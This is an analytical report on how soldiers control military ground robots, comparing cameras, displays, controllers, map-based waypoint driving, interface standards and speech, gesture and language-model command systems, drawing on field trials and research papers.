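An operator can easily miss a robot's tilt on screen because a camera fixed to the robot leans with it. Without a horizon, a wall or a tree in the picture, an even slope can look flat. Chen and colleagues cite teleoperation accidents at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in which operators mistook evenly sloping ground for level ground. That mistake was probably a major cause of the accidents. A Humvee driver can feel the vehicle crossing a steep slope or sinking into sand. Soldiers who controlled robots from another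 vehicle in a US Army trial missed that feel for the terrain, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. They also wanted to hear the robot, since its noise might give away an observation post.

The operator then has to match the video to a map. If north is at the top of the map and the robot is heading south, a track that forks left in the video forks right on the map. The software can rotate the map so the robot's heading is always at the top, but then the map turns at every bend and no longer matches the one the infantry are using to describe their position. If the operator has turned the camera to one side, he has to allow for that too.

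### More cameras and wider lenses

None of the four cameras on Rivero's Talon robot pointed down at the ground in front of its tracks, so he had to drive it slowly down the ravine while his team and the soldiers guarding them sat exposed. He writes for Modern War Institute that the team could see the scene properly only by raising a camera mast on their armoured vehicle.

An extra camera therefore helps most when it shows something the others can't. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Hughes and Lewis in which operators searched better with a second camera they could turn independently of the robot. But operators have to check and remember every added view, and people often miss changes when they switch between views.

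The extra views also share the link, so four equal video streams over a 10-megabit-per-second connection get 2.5 megabits per second each. Sending one good driving picture and three small, slowly updated ones would use the link better, though the driving picture's frame rate can't drop too low. French and colleagues, whose experiments the same review cites, recommended at least eight frames a second for teleoperating a ground robot.

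A wide-angle lens needs no extra bandwidth, but it spreads the same pixels over more of the scene. If a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, each degree gets about 21 pixels. At 120 degrees, each gets about 11, so a distant mine or wire becomes harder to spot. The squeezed scene also makes the robot seem to move faster, and drivers respond by slowing down. A wide view helps most with turning and with navigating unfamiliar ground, but it can cause motion sickness.

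Two cameras side by side can restore some depth perception. Scribner and Gombash found that this stereo view helped drivers avoid obstacles, and other driving research suggests that it especially helps with ditches. A study of shipboard crane operators found no such benefit. Stereo can nearly double the video sent over the link, and in Scribner and Gombash's experiment it also increased stress and motion sickness.

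Hidden tilt is much easier to remedy. A sensor can send the robot's forward and sideways tilt as two numbers, and the control unit can draw a small leaning vehicle next to the video. This takes almost no bandwidth, but the operator has to remember to look at the drawing. Rotating the video to keep the true horizon level would remove that need, but it would cut off the corners of the picture.

Adding displays can also shrink the video, which the driver needs most. *Design and evaluation of immersive 3D teleoperation of field robots* (2015) criticises the usual console, on which a small, low-resolution video window competes for attention with a lot of other data. An operator on a supply run could do without most of that data while steering, so a control unit might enlarge the video when he touches the stick and bring back the map when he stops.

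### Seeing the robot from outside

An operator can more easily judge whether a robot will fit through a gap when the screen shows the robot and the gap together. Software can create this view without an outside camera. A laser scanner on the robot measures distances to nearby surfaces, and a computer assembles the measurements into a three-dimensional map. The computer then draws the robot in the middle of the map, much as a video game shows a car from behind. Because the robot and the gap are drawn to the same scale, the operator no longer has to guess the robot's width.

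*Turn off the television!* tested a display of this kind, with no live video, on a remote exploration task in which the robot navigated for itself to varying degrees. It reported that the display needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than teleoperation, could reduce human error and gave operators a stronger feeling of control. The lower bandwidth is plausible because a wall needs to be sent only once, while video sends it again in every frame.

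A laser map shows the shapes of objects and little else. Tall grass may look solid, a thin wire may not appear, and a crouching soldier can resemble a tree stump. A crew near the front would also need pictures, perhaps a single photograph each time the operator taps on an unclear shape.

An outside view may also keep the operator's attention from narrowing. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Thomas and Wickens in which people who saw a scene as if from inside it tended to fixate on part of it more than people with a wider view from outside. The operator still needs the view from the robot to line up its wheels, so a display that lets him switch between the two views seems better than one that offers only one.

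Even an ordinary map can greatly help the rest of the crew. In the trial AFCEA reported, a general was delighted with a map on which soldiers could see themselves and the robots and send one another drawings. The soldiers still complained that they could not sense the terrain, so the map evidently did not make up for that.

### An aerial drone as the robot's eyes

A small drone can give the operator a live view of the robot and the ground around it from above. If the drone hovers at 60 metres with a camera that covers 70 degrees from side to side, the picture shows ground 84 metres across, which a robot moving at 10 km/h needs about 30 seconds to cross. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, an anti-tank mine 30 centimetres across appears about seven pixels wide, enough to show that something is there, though perhaps not what it is.

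Ukrainian crews already use drones to help operate ground robots. In Kirichenko's account of the 92nd Brigade, discussed above, operators steer by landmarks they see through a nearby drone's camera. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that drones provided continuous overhead surveillance and targeting data to the remote operator of the machine-gun robot said to have held a position for 45 days.

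That robot, a Droid TW 12.7, has its own targeting cameras. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* lists a narrow, a wide and a thermal camera, plus software that can flag soldiers more than 600 metres away. The crew still used drones, which suggests that a view from above was useful. But nobody compared the robot's performance with and without drones, and it is easier to spot an approaching soldier from the air than to judge whether a robot can cross a ditch.

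A drone camera pointed straight down shows depth poorly, so a trench, a puddle and a shadow can look alike. Branches also hide the track. An angled view shows the sides of objects, but walls and banks hide part of the ground behind them.

The drone also needs a pilot, batteries and a link of its own. If each flight lasts 30 minutes, a two-hour supply run needs at least four flights, with a second drone ready at each change so that the driver never loses the view. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, because people still operate them remotely. The drone adds another person to each run, unless its pilot can watch several robots on the same road.

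It is also hard for an operator to combine a drone's view with the robot's. According to Chen and colleagues, a striking detail on one screen can take most of an operator's attention and lead him to misjudge the whole scene. The display can help by turning the drone's picture to match the robot's heading and by shading the area that the robot's camera covers. Without such a display, the drone pilot can guide the driver around obstacles by voice. This spares the driver a second screen but makes him depend on another person's sense of left and right. The Modern War Institute proposes that drones pass navigation data straight to the robot, which would require more autonomy than most robots have now.

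### Screens on the head and in the hand

Head-mounted displays are meant to let a soldier watch the robot without looking down. Redden, Pettitt and colleagues tested one at Fort Benning, Georgia, and reported the results in *Scaling Robotic Displays* (2010). Thirty-six soldiers teleoperated a PackBot, a small tracked robot, along a marked lane about 200 metres long and one metre wide. Tents, hills and a tunnel hid the robot, so the soldiers had to drive by its camera. They were also supposed to find dummy bombs and target silhouettes.

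Each soldier completed the course with two displays, a handheld 6.5-inch screen and a tiny screen mounted on goggles in front of one eye. With each display, he drove the robot once while walking along with it and once in bounds, standing still while the robot moved and then catching up. The researchers varied the order to balance out practice and fatigue, and excluded one soldier with extreme results.

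| Average per run | Handheld, in bounds | Handheld, walking | Goggles, in bounds | Goggles, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 218 s | 240 s | 254 s | 288 s |
| Driving errors, such as hitting an object | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Times off course | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Bombs and targets found | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Workload as soldiers rated it (higher is worse) | 39 | 41 | 45 | 50 |

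With the handheld screen, soldiers were faster, made fewer errors, stayed on course better and had a lower workload, but the number of items they found did not differ significantly. Driving in bounds reduced errors and helped soldiers find more items, but did not significantly change the time or the workload. Even in the fastest condition, the robot averaged only about 3.3 km/h.

Soldiers complained of eyestrain 23 times with the goggles and four times with the handheld screen. The goggles fogged up and slipped, and soldiers who wore glasses had to take them off. One soldier had to close an eye to see the display, so he could not walk and drive the robot at the same time. Glare was a bigger problem on the handheld screen, despite its sunshade.

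These results count against those goggles more than against head-mounted displays in general. The goggles had a lower resolution than the handheld screen, and the two displays came with different hand controls, which may explain part of the gap. Newer goggles may be sharper and fit over glasses. But with both displays, soldiers who were supposed to keep walking stopped about five times per run, so they moved in bounds instead of continuously. A better screen would not solve that problem. Redden and colleagues concluded that most soldiers would not be able to drive a robot while moving until robots could do more of the navigation themselves.

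A soldier studying the robot's video isn't watching for the enemy, even if goggles keep his head up. We should therefore measure heads-down time as the time his attention is on the robot, wherever the screen is. If he can lower the screen, he can get all of his own view back at once. In another experiment the report cites, soldiers firing from a fixed position hit targets better and shot sooner with a small display on the forearm than with one on the head.

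The screen does not have to be large. In an earlier trial in the same series, soldiers seated under a tent could drive small, slow robots adequately with a 3.5-inch screen. An operator needs a better picture to drive a robot past craters in the dark at 10 km/h, so the trial does not show that a phone is big enough for a Ukrainian supply run.

### Sticks, buttons and touchscreens

With a spring-loaded stick, the operator can feel how far he has moved it, and it returns to the centre when he lets go. A touchscreen gives no such feedback, so he has to look at his fingers or risk steering with a thumb that has slid off the control. But tapping a point on a map is much quicker than pushing a cursor there with a stick.

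| Control unit | Precision | Weight | Learning time | Heads-down time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with joystick | Good for driving and for detailed map work | Heaviest; works best on a table or in a vehicle | Long if the software has many menus | Long, and the operator usually has to sit |
| Tablet | Good on a map, poor for steering by touch | Light enough to carry, but occupies both hands | Short for basic map tasks | Long when steering, short when placing a few points |
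| Game controller with a screen | Good for steering and turning a camera, slow on a map | A few hundred grams, plus the screen | Short for soldiers who play video games | Fingers work by feel, but eyes stay on the video |
| Wearable unit | Limited by small controls and a small screen | Spreads the load over a vest or wrist | Depends on how many functions share a button | Allows quick glances, but driving needs long ones |

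Individual models vary, and crews often combine types, such as a tablet for the map and a game controller for steering. On wearable units, operators can give some commands by speech or gesture.

Designers can shrink a controller by making each button smaller or by giving each button several functions. Pettitt, Redden and Carstens (2008) compared these approaches in *Scalability of robotic controllers*. Fifteen soldiers used three controllers to drive a PackBot and operate its arm for surveillance. The largest controller had one function for each control. A smaller one had about as many single-function controls in a different layout, and the third had the fewest controls, each with several functions. The trial assessed performance, workload and ease of use. Before any training, the soldiers also judged how intuitive each controller looked.

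Soldiers' judgements of controllers can be misleading. *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025) compared eight controllers in a US Army laboratory. Twenty soldiers, nearly all infantrymen, drove a robotic vehicle through an obstacle course with seven of the controllers and shot at 20 stationary targets with five, steering and aiming by hand. In the shooting task, they preferred one controller but hit all the targets faster with another. They also drove faster and had fewer collisions with that second controller than with some of the others. An army that chose by soldiers' preferences could therefore have bought the slower controller. The sample was small, and Cheng wants further trials to include fatigue and more realistic targets.

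DefenseScoop's *‘The simpler, the better’* reports that simplicity was the lesson of soldiers' trials of robotic vehicle controllers, but a controller with four buttons is not always simpler to use than one with twelve. If one of the four drives the robot in one mode and moves its arm in another, an exhausted operator can forget which mode he is in. It is safer to give the stop command and other urgent functions their own controls and put rarely used settings in a menu.

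Claims about wearable units need the same caution. Mobility Engineering's *Man-Wearable Control Units for Military Robotics* argues that a vest-worn controller for the Gladiator robot improved both control of the robot and cohesion of the fire team, because the operator could do other work when he was not driving. That is plausible during pauses, but the Fort Benning results suggest that he can do little else while driving, and the team has to cover him.

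### From steering to marking a map

The best control unit also depends on how much the robot does by itself. A teleoperator spends nearly all his time watching the video, while an operator who sets waypoints spends most of it looking at the map. A steering mistake with the stick shows up within a second or so, but a misplaced waypoint may send the robot off the track several minutes later.

Touchscreens make such mistakes easy. If a tablet's map is 20 centimetres wide and shows two kilometres, a fingertip one centimetre across covers 100 metres. Zooming in until the map shows 200 metres reduces that to 10 metres, which is still wider than most tracks. The software therefore needs to let the operator adjust each point precisely or snap it to a track on the map, though snapping is unreliable where the map shows a track that no longer exists.

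A robot moving at 6 km/h takes ten minutes to cover one kilometre, and steering it takes nearly continuous attention. If the operator instead places ten waypoints, at five seconds each, and checks on the robot for three seconds in every 20, he spends about two minutes and 20 seconds looking at the screen. This frees over seven and a half minutes, but in pieces of 17 seconds, which are long enough to answer the radio or scan the tree line but too short to plan the next day's route. The time saved disappears if he repeatedly has to get the robot out of ditches.

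When an operator assigns a robot a whole task, he has to check the route its software plans. He has to notice, for example, that the route crosses a field the infantry mined yesterday, which is harder than avoiding the field when drawing the route himself. A display that draws the route over recent drone pictures, each marked with its date, would help him catch such errors before the robot leaves.

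Handing control back to the operator is a weak point of waypoint driving. If the robot stops at a fallen tree, he has to move from the map to the video, work out which way the camera faces and find the control stick. The control unit can save him several seconds by automatically opening the right camera view and showing the last few metres of the robot's path. Systems that offer waypoints therefore still need good manual controls, even if the operator rarely uses them.

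### 550 models and one soldier

Each model of robot may come with its own control unit, menus and button layout. BGR reports that Ukraine's military has about 550 UGV models from 270 domestic manufacturers. Even if each manufacturer used one interface for all its robots, there could be up to 270 interfaces. The real number is probably lower, since manufacturers can use the same commercial game controllers and software. A single brigade also operates only some of the models.

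Ivan Halenko, the Ukrainian officer whose complaints BGR relays, mentioned incompatible motors, bolts and power connectors, but not controllers. For a crew trying to repair a robot overnight, a missing connector may well be the bigger problem. Controls that differ between robots cause other problems. A soldier who learned on a robot whose left stick steers, then takes over one whose left stick turns the camera, is likely to fall back on his first habit when an FPV drone approaches. He also can't borrow a neighbouring crew's control unit when his own breaks.

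Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that the amount of training an operator needs is already one of the obstacles to using more robots. An operator who has learned to plan routes and deal with jamming can use those skills on another robot, but has to learn a new set of menus.

The US Army has worked on interfaces for supervising robots for over two decades. Tierney, Protzman and Samples wrote in *Human-Robot Teaming* (2005) that every unmanned system in service had its own interface. They wanted controls with the same look and feel on everything from a vehicle console to a handheld device. A workshop that year, summarised in the National Academies' *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), found that research on interfaces that scale across devices was still at an early stage.

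Later prototypes showed that one controller could run very different machines. C4ISRNET describes an Army demonstration in which a controller from the defence company QinetiQ operated a Raven drone, a Talon-class ground robot and ground sensors. The Army had pursued this for about a decade before its Interoperability Profile, a set of common standards for robots and their controllers, made it possible. A manufacturer's demonstration shows that the connection works, but not how well a tired soldier would switch between the machines.

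Common standards give every robot the same basic set of messages. The control unit sends "go to this point" in an agreed format, and software on each robot translates it into commands for that robot's motors. The robot also reports its position, battery level and faults in an agreed format.

The Android Team Awareness Kit, a map application that US forces use on phones and tablets to share positions and markings, is a natural place to display those reports. Soldiers who already use it would not have to learn a new map. The operator could see the infantry's latest position next to the robot's without copying it by hand and perhaps getting a digit wrong. However, if all the robots depend on one application, a bad update or a security breach could affect every robot at once.

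Manufacturers have good reasons to build the robot and its controls together. They can tune the steering to the vehicle's weight and the delay in its control link, and test the emergency stop on one known combination of hardware. When Russian jamming changes, a small company can rewrite its software overnight without waiting for a standards committee to approve a new message type. A common standard may also lack commands for the equipment that makes a robot useful, such as a particular winch or mine-laying mechanism. Manufacturers have a commercial motive too, because a unit whose operators have trained on one company's controls is less likely to buy from another.

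These reasons are strongest for steering and special equipment and weakest for the map. An army could require every robot to share its position, video and battery level with a common map application, and to accept waypoints if it can follow them. It could also standardize the layout of the main driving controls and the emergency stop, but let manufacturers tune how the vehicle responds. A soldier taking over an unfamiliar robot would then have to learn its handling and special equipment, but would already know how to find it on the map and stop it.

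## Can soldiers direct robots by speech and gesture?

Even a standard map and controls take a soldier's eyes off his surroundings and at least one hand off his weapon. Speech and gesture could leave his eyes free, and often his hands too. Infantry already direct one another this way. Hartnett, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Wearable Concepts for Gesture-Based Robot Control, Direction Localization, and Communication*, note that soldiers use hand and arm signals when they have to keep quiet or when gunfire and explosions drown out voices and radios. If a robot responded to the same words and signals, soldiers would have little new to learn.

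The US Army Research Laboratory has worked on directing robots by speech and gesture for years. Hill, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)*, quote an Army general who asked for "a robot that acts like my bird dog." They found voice control promising because it is light and hands-free, but concluded that operators still need manual controls for continuous processes.

Delay makes it hard to steer a robot by voice. If a robot is moving at 10 km/h, and a soldier takes half a second to say "stop" and the software another half-second to process the word, the robot travels 2.8 metres before it starts to brake, on top of the distance it covers while the soldier reacts. Speech and gesture therefore suit robots that can carry out a whole task, or at least a defined movement, by themselves. Spoken orders are of little use with the teleoperated robots that most crews now use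 in combat.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a soldier tells a robot, "Go behind that building and watch the road." The software must first recognise the words. It estimates which speech sounds the microphone picked up and looks for the most probable sentence. Some recognisers choose only among sentences their designers listed. They make fewer mistakes because they have fewer alternatives, but they can't recognise "get round the back of that house" unless it is on the list.

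The software then parses the sentence into two actions, going and watching, and works out that "behind that building" belongs to the first and "the road" to the second. The soldier has not said how long the robot should watch or what it should report, so the software must use defaults or ask.

Then the software has to match the words to places, which researchers call grounding. If the robot's map contains three buildings, "that building" probably means the one the soldier is looking at, but the robot may not have data on where he is looking. "Behind" could mean the side away from the soldier, the side away from the robot or the side opposite the front door. The first two are different places if the soldier and the robot are standing on different sides of the building.

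Software can treat grounding as a problem of probability. It scores the possible meanings against the words and the robot's map, then picks the most probable. This is difficult because there can be so many meanings to score. Ten yes-or-no choices about what a phrase refers to give 1,024 combinations. If the software assumes the choices are independent, it can make ten separate judgements instead.

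Barber, Howard and Walter, in *A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming* (2016), used this shortcut and added another. Their software had up to 2,341,684 elements of meaning to search, such as objects, regions and actions. It first inferred which kinds a sentence was likely to need, then searched only those. In the training examples, this left an average of 4,528 elements per phrase, about one in 500.

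After grounding, the software has to plan. Hill and her colleagues worked through a similar order, "Watch the back of that building and report suspicious activity." The robot would have to choose an observation point, find a safe path to it and approach along the wall. There it would identify the exits, detect people and send updates before rejoining the unit. The team envisioned this for an experiment later that year, and it required far more autonomy than waypoint driving.

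The robot would also show which building it had picked, for example by pointing a laser at it. This is a good form of confirmation because the soldier can check it without looking at a screen. In battle, though, the enemy might see the laser too. The robot then has to execute the plan, and it can still fail, for example by getting stuck in a ditch behind the building.

### How errors add up

An order can fail at any of these steps. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the software recognises the words correctly 95 per cent of the time, parses them correctly 90 per cent of the time and picks the right place 90 per cent of the time. If the stages fail independently, the share of orders that get through all three is:

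0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77

Nearly a quarter of orders go wrong, although each stage seems reliable by itself. For 95 per cent of orders to succeed, each of the three stages would have to work about 98.3 per cent of the time. In practice, failures tend to cluster, since a muffled sentence is hard both to recognise and to parse. Clustering raises the overall success rate somewhat but concentrates failures in noisy moments, when a soldier may most need the robot to obey.

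Clarifying questions can correct some of the errors. Out of 100 orders, the software interprets 77 correctly and 23 incorrectly. If it flags 15 of the 23 as doubtful and asks about them, and the soldier's answers fix 13, the success rate rises to 90 per cent. Two orders fail despite the question, and eight go wrong without warning. Those eight are the most dangerous, because the robot sets off for the wrong building while the soldier believes it is going to the right one.

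Clarifying questions take time. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript in which a person tells a robot to go through "the doorway". The robot's side replies that there is more than one doorway and asks, "The one to my left?" The person in effect says yes, and the robot's side acknowledges the answer. About eight seconds pass from the start of the reply to the acknowledgement, during which an FPV drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 160 metres.

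If the software also asks about ten orders that it had interpreted correctly, the soldier has to answer 25 questions per hundred orders. At eight seconds each, they take a little over three minutes, which is acceptable on a quiet supply run. In a firefight he may not answer at all, so the robot needs a default, such as staying behind cover. Designers can shorten the exchange by having the robot propose an answer, as in the transcript, instead of asking "Which doorway?" But a soldier who hears too many unnecessary questions may start saying yes without thinking.

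### How a robot reads a hand signal

Gesture recognition usually uses either a camera or sensors that the soldier wears. With a camera, software finds the soldier in the robot's video, estimates where his shoulders, elbows and wrists are in each frame, and compares their movement with stored examples. He does not have to wear anything, but he must stay in the robot's view and in enough light.

Gestures are also hard to recognise at a distance. With the camera from the previous section that gives about 21 pixels per degree, a soldier 1.8 metres tall appears about 43 pixels high at 50 metres, and his hand is only two or three pixels wide. The software might recognise a sweep of the arm but could not count fingers. It also has to work out which of several soldiers is giving the order and which is waving to a friend.

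A glove avoids most of these problems. Barber and his co-authors sewed bend sensors along the fingers and put motion sensors and a compass in a box on the back of the hand. The wearer closes his fist to begin a gesture and opens it to finish, which marks the movements the software should interpret. Raising a fist beside the head pauses the robot. Swinging an arm from behind the head to the front, a gesture copied from the Army's signal to advance, makes the robot resume.

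Starting a gesture with a fist makes it easier for the software to recognise, but soldiers also close their hands round rifles, ropes and stretchers. The glove could register such a grip as the start of a gesture, or soldiers might have to let go of what they are holding to give an order. Only a small set of gestures can be both easy to remember and easy to tell apart, and the glove recognised nine.

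Pointing could help a robot identify "that building", but the direction must be measured accurately. A five-degree error misses a target 100 metres away by nearly 9 metres, which may be enough to select the house next door. A rifle or an armoured vehicle can disturb the compass used to measure the direction. Hartnett and her colleagues mention that researchers have made pointing more precise by combining it with speech or with a circle drawn on a map, but drawing the circle means the soldier has to use a screen again.

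Hartnett and colleagues also tested a teleoperation glove with 24 officer candidates at Fort Benning; the robot-control results cover 19 of them. Each drove a small tracked robot along an obstacle course and then used its arm to touch a target, once with an Xbox game controller and once with the glove. They drove with the glove by extending two fingers, and turned by moving one or the other up or down. They bent their index finger to move the robot's arm.

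| Average per run | Game controller | Glove |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 77 s | 97 s |
| Time spent moving the arm | 55 s | 41 s |
| Distance from the centre of the target | 3.4 cm | 6.4 cm |
| Mock bombs hit (difference not significant) | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Compared with a game controller, the glove slowed driving by about a quarter. It sped up the robot's arm by about the same proportion, but the arm landed almost twice as far from the centre of the target. Most workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Nine soldiers preferred the controller, mainly because they already knew it, and eight preferred the glove.

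Hartnett and her colleagues point out that the glove's sensors weigh about 70 grams, compared with 205 for the controller, and that a soldier wearing the glove can get to his rifle faster. The glove freed one of his hands, but he still had to watch the robot's video on a small screen, so it did not reduce his heads-down time. The results are also of little use for judging the accuracy of hand signals, because steering with a finger is a different task from recognising a gesture that means "halt".

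The report cites a 2001 demonstration in which AnthroTronix achieved 100 per cent recognition of hand signals. The company also developed the glove used in this experiment, and two of its employees co-wrote the report. A perfect score is believable for a few distinct gestures in a controlled test, but I would not expect it with soldiers crawling through rubble.

### Combined interfaces

Barber, Howard and Walter connected their glove to a speech recogniser and a tablet, which showed a map, live video and the robot's status. The robot, a modified four-wheeled Husky, could navigate to named objects by itself. A soldier could send it to the back of a building with a voice command, pause it with a gesture and get a spoken or visual reply.

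The speech recogniser accepted only seven listed sentence patterns, and each order had to start with the robot's call sign so that the robot would not act on ordinary conversation. A typical order was "husky, navigate to the car near the building". The test vocabulary included four kinds of object: buildings, cars, traffic barrels and fire hydrants. An order to watch a road fitted none of the patterns. The glove could detect pointing, but the software did not yet use it in orders, so a speaker could not point to show the robot which building "that building" meant.

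Barber and his co-authors wanted the interface to process an order within an average of two seconds. They tested the parts separately, with 200 samples of each of eight gestures and ten repetitions of 56 spoken orders. Spoken orders took a median of 0.57 seconds in total, and the slowest took about 1.7 seconds. Converting the text into instructions for the robot took nearly all of that time. Lengthy and complicated orders took longer to convert, but all the test orders produced correct instructions.

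These figures cover only computing time, measured from when the speaker finished. Saying one of the longer orders, such as telling the robot which side of a barrel to pass on its way to a hydrant behind a building, takes another five or six seconds. The abstract lists accuracy among the results, but the paper refers readers to earlier publications for it. The one earlier result it cites is that the recogniser correctly classified 98.96 per cent of a set of robot commands. The timing tests show that the computer would be quick enough, but computing speed was probably never the main obstacle, and the tests did not involve soldiers giving orders under realistic conditions.

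People have used the interface outdoors. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2015), in *Field Assessment Of Multimodal Communication For Dismounted Human-Robot Teams*, reported that participants' initial experience was positive. Hill, Barber and Evans (2015), in *Achieving The Vision Of Effective Soldier-Robot Teaming*, also found that people liked the interface and that it performed well, though it needed some improvement. Participants in a field study asked for more intuitive gestures, which weakens the case for a technology promoted as something people already know how to use. Soldiers' approval is also weak evidence of performance, as Cheng's controller trials showed.

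A new interface also has to be better than the device a soldier would otherwise use. Tan, Ho and Soo (2016) compared speech and gesture with a smartphone interface in *Naturalistic Human-Robot Interaction Design for Control of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. They were designing for soldiers on foot in cities who had to manage digital information systems as well as a UGV, and they hoped to reduce physical and mental workload. A smartphone is hard to beat for choosing a point on a map, since one tap replaces a sentence that the robot might misunderstand. Speech has a better chance with simple orders given on the move, when taking out the phone would take longer than talking.

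MINOTAUR, a prototype by the American company Charles River Analytics and its partner 5D Robotics, was built around such simple orders. The robot carries supplies and follows a soldier on foot, who controls it with voice, hand signals and a wristwatch-sized unit. He can have the robot follow his exact path or let it find its own way behind him. The unit shows whether the robot has received an order, is still processing it or has begun to carry it out. A log marks failed orders in red and shows whether he gave each one by voice, gesture or touch, so he can switch to voice if his gestures keep failing.

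Following a soldier suits speech and gesture control because one word or signal can start half an hour of useful work. The robot finds the soldier with its own sensors, so nobody has to describe a destination. The developers demonstrated MINOTAUR at a Marine Corps robot-control challenge in 2016. According to Charles River Analytics, the demonstration included following a leader, recognising speech and gestures, and exploring and mapping autonomously. Charles River Analytics' *MINOTAUR* claims that the system will reduce soldiers' mental burden and increase their trust, but gives no number of participants, recognition rates or workload scores. The demonstration makes it credible that the parts can work together, but does not show how often they fail.

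### Hidden people in place of software

To build software that understands spoken orders, engineers need examples of how people talk to robots. The Army Research Laboratory collected them by having people secretly do the software's job, a method called Wizard of Oz. In the setup described in *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2017), a participant at a workstation told a small wheeled robot in another place how to explore a building. One hidden experimenter listened, asked any necessary questions by text and turned the orders into simple instructions. A second drove the robot.

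Participants had no live video. They saw a laser map and could ask for photographs, as a crew might over a poor radio link. SCOUT, the collection of these conversations, contains 278 dialogues of about 20 minutes each, with 93 people over four experiments.

| Experiment | Who interpreted the orders | Robot and building | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person typing replies | Real | 30 |
| 2 | A person clicking prepared replies | Real | 30 |
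| 3 | A person clicking prepared replies | Simulated | 188 |
| 4 | Software | Simulated | 30 |

A person drove the robot with a joystick in all four experiments, so the results concern dialogue, not autonomous navigation. Prepared replies made the conversation faster in the second experiment, so participants gave more orders in the same time than in the first. More of the orders also succeeded.

When software took over in the fourth experiment, it got about one word in four wrong. It once transcribed "turn right 45 degrees" as "turn right for you to grieve". If word errors were independent, only about 24 per cent of five-word orders would be free of errors (0.75 to the fifth power). In practice errors cluster, and some are harmless, such as a lost "please".

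Participants in the fourth experiment also spoke in shorter utterances and used only 320 different words between them, compared with 661 to 738 in groups of the same size in the earlier experiments. Lukin and colleagues suspect that the software's limitations led participants to simplify their language or hesitate to try new wordings. In earlier work with the hidden experimenters, by contrast, people gave longer orders and combined several in one sentence as they spent more time with the robot and trusted it more. People therefore seem to speak naturally to a robot only as long as it understands them.

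The laboratory used the conversations to train automatic systems. *ScoutBot* (Lukin, Gervits and colleagues, 2018) describes one that controlled a simulated robot. If a user said only "move forward", ScoutBot asked how far. Letting the robot move until someone told it to stop would have been dangerous over an unreliable link. After training on 1,500 pairs of orders and replies, its classifier chose the right reply 86 per cent of the time on data held back for testing.

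In the fourth SCOUT experiment, the comparable figure ranged from 61 to 75 per cent, depending on the training method. The developers trained the software on the first two experiments and tested it on part of the third, which may explain some of the drop, since new people phrase things differently. But over half of the wrong replies would still have moved the conversation along, so even the weakest version gave a usable reply about 80 per cent of the time.

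ScoutBot could interpret the order "Go to the orange cone", but its simulated robot could not carry it out. The robot moved between one and ten feet at a time, turned by a few fixed angles and could not avoid collisions. The demonstration therefore left out what would have been the hard part for soldiers outdoors, getting the robot to carry out the order. The laboratory's researchers later connected an order-interpreting system to a real Husky robot.

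### Language models as interpreters

Large language models have removed much of the need to list sentences in advance. A model can turn "get round the back of that house and keep an eye on the road" into the same two actions as the original order, even if nobody trained it on that wording. It can also write the result in a format a robot's planner accepts.

*CommandSwarm* (2026) describes such a system for groups of robots. The system takes a spoken or typed order, translates it into English and rejects it if a safety classifier flags it as unsafe or outside the robots' job. A language model then writes a behaviour tree, a branching plan that specifies which action comes next and what to do if one fails. Another program checks that the plan uses only actions from an approved list before passing it to a simulator or to the robots' software.

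These checks can catch a dangerous order or an impossible action, but not a valid plan that differs from what the soldier ordered. If the recogniser mistakes "left" for "right", the order is still safe and the plan still uses approved actions. A language model may make the error harder to notice by turning a garbled sentence into a sensible-looking plan, where an older system would have rejected it. The soldier therefore needs to see or hear which place the robot has chosen.

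*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) deals more directly with bad audio. The researchers combined a speech recogniser with a small language model that converts orders into structured tasks for several aerial drones. They tested the voice system on its own with degraded sound and varied speech, and reported that it generated tasks reliably. The test did not cover how drones carried out those tasks.

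*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a 2026 paper on language models in cars, reports a test in which researchers spoke 30 driving commands into a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone. Software transcribed the commands, and four language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each chose a script to control the vehicle. The researchers compared these choices with those of a simple keyword system. They warned that this measured consistency, not correctness, since the keyword system could also be wrong. Thirty commands are also too few to establish a low failure rate, because even if all 30 had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 10 per cent.

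The two voice tests were bench tests, and CommandSwarm took its speech from a web microphone. The outdoor work with Barber's interface and MINOTAUR is about a decade older and used earlier software. Even together, these tests don't show that soldiers have field-tested modern language models on ground robots. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a commander verbally ordering a UGV to evacuate an unconscious soldier after headquarters refuses to send aircraft, but it states that this capability is fictional.

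With a small model running nearby, the soldier's device can interpret his speech locally and send the robot a few dozen bytes, whereas streaming his voice would take thousands of bytes a second. Barber and his co-authors chose a recogniser that worked offline for a similar reason. If the model needs a distant server, jamming can cut the soldier off from the model as well as from the robot.

### Gunfire, silence and darkness

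Talking and pointing come naturally to soldiers who are near each other and can see the same things, but those conditions often don't hold in battle. The table shows the likely effects, inferred from how the sensors work rather than from trials under fire.

| Condition | Speech | Gesture seen by a camera | Gesture sensed by a glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunfire and engines | Software misses or mishears words | Noise has no direct effect | Noise has no direct effect |
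| Silence discipline | At best a whisper | Works if the enemy can't see it | Works, and can use small movements |
| Unfamiliar accent or dialect | More recognition errors | No effect | No effect |
| Stress and exhaustion | Voice changes, set phrases slip the mind | Movements become hurried or incomplete | Movements become hurried or incomplete |
| Thick gloves | No effect | Finger signals become harder to see | Sensors have to fit the glove |
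| Darkness | No effect | Needs a thermal or night camera | No effect |
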